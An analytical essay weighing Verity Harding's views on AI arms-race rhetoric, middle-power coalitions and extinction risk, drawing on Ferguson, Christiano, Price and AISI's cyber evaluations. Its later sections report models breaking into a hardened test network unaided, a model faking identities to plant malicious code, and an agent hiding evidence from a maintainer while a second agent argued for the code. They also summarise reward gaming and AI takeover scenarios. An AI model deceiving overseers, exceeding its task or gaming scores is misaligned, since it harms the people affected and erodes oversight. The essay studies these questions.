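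She also thinks it is important for Britain and Europe to have their own AI capacity, but says no country, including the United States and China, can build everything. AIxGEO's next phase builds on this point. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu looks for places in the supply chain where smaller states have leverage over larger ones. For instance, China is the biggest source of raw silicon but relies on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69% of what it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

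A coalition couldn't outspend the superpowers. Brookings, an American think tank, cites an estimate that private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and says no group of middle powers can approach such sums. It advises them to focus on critical and regulated uses, where buyers care more about security and control than about cost. This fits Harding's idea reasonably well, because six large customers insisting on the same safety tests would be harder to ignore than one.

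Holding the members together would be difficult. The Netherlands, through ASML, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, have the strongest positions in the supply chain, but neither is on Harding's list. She could add them, but the Dutch government has already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, so it isn't free to use its advantage. Japan and South Korea, which are on the list, have used trade against each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu cites this as a warning against weaponising trade, and it also suggests that such leverage weakens once a country uses it.

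Each member would also be tempted to make a separate deal with Washington. British officials already worry about losing early access to American models. A coalition that asked its members to risk that access would need to offer them something comparable, and Harding hasn't said what that would be.

### Ferguson's case that the race is real

The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees with Harding about the facts. He argues that there are two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and that almost nothing restrains either except money and physical supplies such as chips and electricity. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers China's fear of falling behind rational. Anthropic's Mythos model had found serious flaws in software that much of the world relies on, and he estimates that China would have nothing like it for at least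 six months. He compares this to the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and worries that Beijing might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories before the gap widens.

Yet he ends up close to Harding. He wants détente, an arms control agreement that covers AI, and joint American and Chinese efforts to stop models like Mythos from spreading. He bases this on the nuclear comparison, which she thinks prevents cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they signed the test ban the next year. Fear of an arms race can evidently push rivals into talks as well as drive them apart, and Harding makes little allowance for this.

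Ferguson's claim that China needs to discuss limits now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, conflicts with his own account of the Soviets, who he says refused to discuss limits until they had caught up. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946, when it turned down Washington's proposal for international control of atomic energy. A weaker power may suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it weak. Beijing would have grounds for that suspicion, since Ferguson quotes Anthropic urging American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

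Ferguson also provides some unexpected support for Harding. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported that AI played a large part in the bombing of Iran in 2026. He thinks they almost certainly exaggerated, but that their reports almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. If he is right, exaggerated reports about AI made the rivalry worse.

### Is it the framing or the rivalry?

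In The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, Harding admits that there is "some truth" in the arms race story. She and her critics disagree about how much difference the story itself makes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing want fundamentally different world orders, and that AI is a means of getting the power to shape one. On that view, calling the rivalry an arms race does little to change it.

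A simple model shows when language would affect whether governments race. Each government can either race or hold back. It scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If it puts the chance of its rival racing at *p*, holding back scores 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing scores 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below one third. A speech that raises *p* from a quarter to a half would therefore start a race that neither side wanted. But if racing alone scores 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and language makes no difference.

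So a lot depends on how much a lead is worth. Arbel and Tokson think it is worth little, because rivals catch up fast. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is good even for the country that does it. But Ferguson thinks six months with a model like Mythos could matter enormously. Harding's argument needs Arbel and Tokson to be roughly right, though she puts more effort into criticising the arms race language than into showing that leads don't last.

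China's behaviour doesn't fit either side's argument well. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that the state hasn't gathered computing power in one place as a crash programme would require. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity. This suggests that Americans are wrong to say China is racing to build artificial general intelligence. But they have been telling that story since 2017, and if it were strongly self-fulfilling, China should have started to fit it by now.

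The best direct evidence for Harding's mechanism is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

American policy suggests otherwise. President Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China in order to win the race, and President Trump's advisers have argued for selling China chips for the same reason. Since people can use the race to justify opposite policies, it probably isn't why they choose one over the other. Talk of a race hasn't ruled out cooperation either. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and a year later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control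 over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, according to Transformer, with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading for the Americans. Ferguson also quotes Bessent as saying that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over".

Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving officials the same facts about Chinese AI, describing them to half the group as an arms race, and asking everyone what they would fund or forbid. The missile gap provides a rougher, historical test. Satellite photographs disproved the gap in 1961, so a build-up that depended on belief in it should have slowed. Kennedy's government continued the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand long-range missiles in service. By then the air force, the manufacturers and members of Congress with factories in their districts all had their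 own reasons to continue, which is the kind of domestic pressure Freedman describes. Correcting the story about AI may also do less good once the money is committed. Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

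## Whether warnings of human extinction distract from other harms

Harding's greatest fear about AI is that competition between states will get out of hand. In July 2026 she told Khalili that Washington's nationalism about AI was evidence of a worst-case scenario taking shape. Many AI researchers are more afraid that AI systems will escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Harding doesn't believe this will happen. She also thinks it is wrong to compare the danger to nuclear war, and that talking about it takes attention and money away from nearer harms. Any one of these three claims could be wrong without the others being wrong.

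### Harding's statements since 2023

Harding (2023), in *Beware the Squirrel*, a guest post for the newsletter Comment is Freed on 17 May, wrote that she had watched people frighten audiences with AI since at least 2016. Doing the same would be easier and more dramatic, she added, "But I just don't think that it's true." She blamed ChatGPT for the revival of the fear. People had relied on AI for years in spam filters and recommendations without thinking of it as AI. Then a company released a system that wrote like a person, and an idea she had thought "largely confined to the fringe" reached a much bigger audience. (She also mentioned leaving DeepMind "a couple of years ago", which puts her departure around 2021, earlier than her biographies imply.)

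A reader posted excerpts from the rest of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Linkpost Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding*. In the excerpts, Harding goes "out on a limb" and says that superintelligent AI is "not going to cause human extinction". She still calls AI dangerous, and worries that people will use systems that don't work as advertised, hand over decisions that a human should make, or let governments use AI in ways that upset their relationship with citizens.

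In July 2024 Harding said she didn't believe AI would outsmart and kill us, but that she took seriously the risk of people using it to attack infrastructure. She doesn't appear to have revised either view since.

### Is the danger real?

Harding reasonably asks people who spread alarm to explain how extinction would be possible "really, in the physical world". An AI system would have to acquire a goal that conflicted with human survival, hide it from the people testing it, get control of laboratories, factories or weapons, and defeat every government that tried to stop it. People would have chances to interrupt this along the way. Harding also recalls earlier warnings from the excitement of 2015 to 2017, when there was a "dizzying" number of articles and reports about the paperclip machine, an imaginary AI that destroys everything else to make more paperclips.

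Her point about ChatGPT may explain why the public became frightened in 2023, but it doesn't explain why AI researchers were. On 30 May, thirteen days after her essay, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who signed for Google DeepMind, ran DeepMind while Harding was its head of policy. These people understood the technology behind ChatGPT. The magazine Undark questioned what to make of a warning from the people who build and sell the technology. The statement gave no mechanism or probability for extinction, so it shows that well-informed people were worried but doesn't answer Harding's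 question.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the burden of proof should fall on the other side. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024, first circulated as a preprint in 2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that made much the same case as Harding. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

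Harding expects someone to tell her that even a 0.01% chance of extinction would justify doing everything possible to prevent it. That chance is a thousand times Price's limit and, with eight billion people alive, amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. Someone who is going out on a limb can't be certain enough to meet his standard. Harding answers the 0.01% argument with "sure", then complains about how much money the subject gets. Her answer is better than it looks, because Price's rule covers only when a danger deserves study. How much to spend on it also depends on whether the research would make anyone safer.

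Critics say that arguments like Price's would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Some are now very high. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and puts the risk for next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

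Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and pursuing their own goals, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would consider it a catastrophe even if nobody did. Harding's statements are about AI killing people. Even if she is right that AI won't cause extinction, she could be wrong about existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human control.

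Christiano's figures are personal judgements, but he offers some of the explanation Harding asks for. Developers reward a model for getting high scores, which isn't quite the same as rewarding it for helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring. He expects this to become more dangerous as models get harder to supervise. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also described a concrete scenario and gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. His 10% figure is presumably lower because people might keep such a system under control.

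### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published some of the best recent evidence on dangerous capabilities. It had tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten even the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April.

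*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it, and had to obtain an administrator's password in scrambled form. The testers gave it only that objective. It had to do its own security research, and it built or repaired tools as it went. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably refers to one of the quicker of that model's 12 runs.

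Several things made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. One of the usual Windows defences was off, and a mistake in setting up the router let the models skip a stage. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike the networks of most real organisations.

Another evaluator, the security company Irregular, reached a more mixed conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two successful models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion means avoiding detection, the lack of defenders in AISI's test matters a good deal. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding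 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it couldn't rule out capabilities at its framework's "critical" level.

AISI's testers acted as the attacker by choosing the target, removing the safeguards and telling the model to attack. A criminal or a hostile state could misuse an unprotected copy of a similar model in the same way. Harding was right to take attacks on infrastructure seriously, although AISI simulated a research company's network and a power station would present different obstacles.

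The test provides less evidence about loss of control, because the models did what the testers told them to do. A takeover would require a system that had aims its developers didn't intend, acted on them, and resisted attempts to stop it. Skill at breaking into networks would help such a system spread or seize computing power. Zero Energy measured that skill, but not what the models would do if nobody asked them to attack anything.

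Other AISI tests come closer to this question. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated software projects. Christiano described a similar AISI evaluation in Toronto. While working on an assigned task, a Claude agent posted malicious code and hid the evidence from the software's maintainer. It then set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code, according to Field. This is evidence that models will deceive people who get in the way of a task, but it is weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own, which the takeover Christiano describes would require.

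### The comparison with nuclear war

Harding objects to the comparison with nuclear war because nuclear weapons already existed when people campaigned against them. People knew from Hiroshima what one bomb could do to a city, and governments could count missiles and negotiate over them. Nobody has built an AI system that could exterminate humanity, and experts disagree about what one would look like, so it is hard to write a treaty about it. Comparing AI to nuclear war also makes the danger seem better established than it is.

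But the 2023 statement mentioned pandemics too, and governments prepare for viruses that haven't appeared yet. Harding also admires rules that forbade things before anyone had done them, such as the fourteen-day rule and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Her own account of history implies that the early stages of a technology are a good time to set limits.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. In August 1939, six years before the first nuclear explosion, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that such a weapon might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The warning was right about the physics, so waiting for the weapon to exist would have been a mistake. But the warning also helped to start the American bomb programme. Christiano's advice carries some of the same risk. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until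 they can protect their secrets, partly because China might otherwise steal a superintelligent system, and an official could easily take that as a reason to race.

### Attention and money

Harding calls extinction a distraction mainly because it competes with other harms for research funding. Technology companies pay for some work on ethics and safety, but they spend far more on building products, so independent researchers depend on philanthropists and governments. If those funders decide that extinction matters most, she argues, there will be less money for people who study bias, accountability and transparency. To critics who say that funding the two kinds of work isn't a zero-sum game, she replies, "Well, actually, it is."

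In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from problems such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people in the industry have criticized warnings of extreme danger as well as made them. That complicates the suspicion, encouraged by Harding's charge about the arms race story, that such warnings mainly serve the laboratories.

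Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

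The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest distraction. But the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment.

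The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't rule out an effect from years of such coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that concern about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Public concern also differs from policymakers' attention. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a minister has to choose which bill to introduce, and a foundation has to choose which grant to refuse. Harding was writing about funders, so the experiments don't test her main claim.

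She may be right that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. But if warnings of extinction have so little effect on people, they probably aren't distracting them much from other harms either.

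Researchers could test Harding's claim about money by tracking grants. They would need to know whether organisations working on bias and accountability lost funding after 2023, and whether the funders who turned to extinction risk would otherwise have supported those organisations. A donor who gives only out of fear of extinction hasn't taken money from research on bias.

AISI's history doesn't fully support either side. Britain founded it in November 2023, when ministers were discussing extinction, and concern about extreme dangers helped to pay for its work testing models for hacking skills, which Harding considers a serious threat. But when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, which left out another of her priorities.

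Price recommends working on present and future dangers together, and quotes a paper on how decisions made now can constrain later ones. Stephen Cave, one of the academics who commended Harding's book, co-wrote the paper. The two kinds of work overlap in places. A legal power to inspect an AI model and halt its release, which MPs say Britain lacks, could help against both criminal hackers and a system that its developers couldn't control. But a law on police cameras would do nothing about an uncontrollable system, and Parliament has time for only a limited number of bills.
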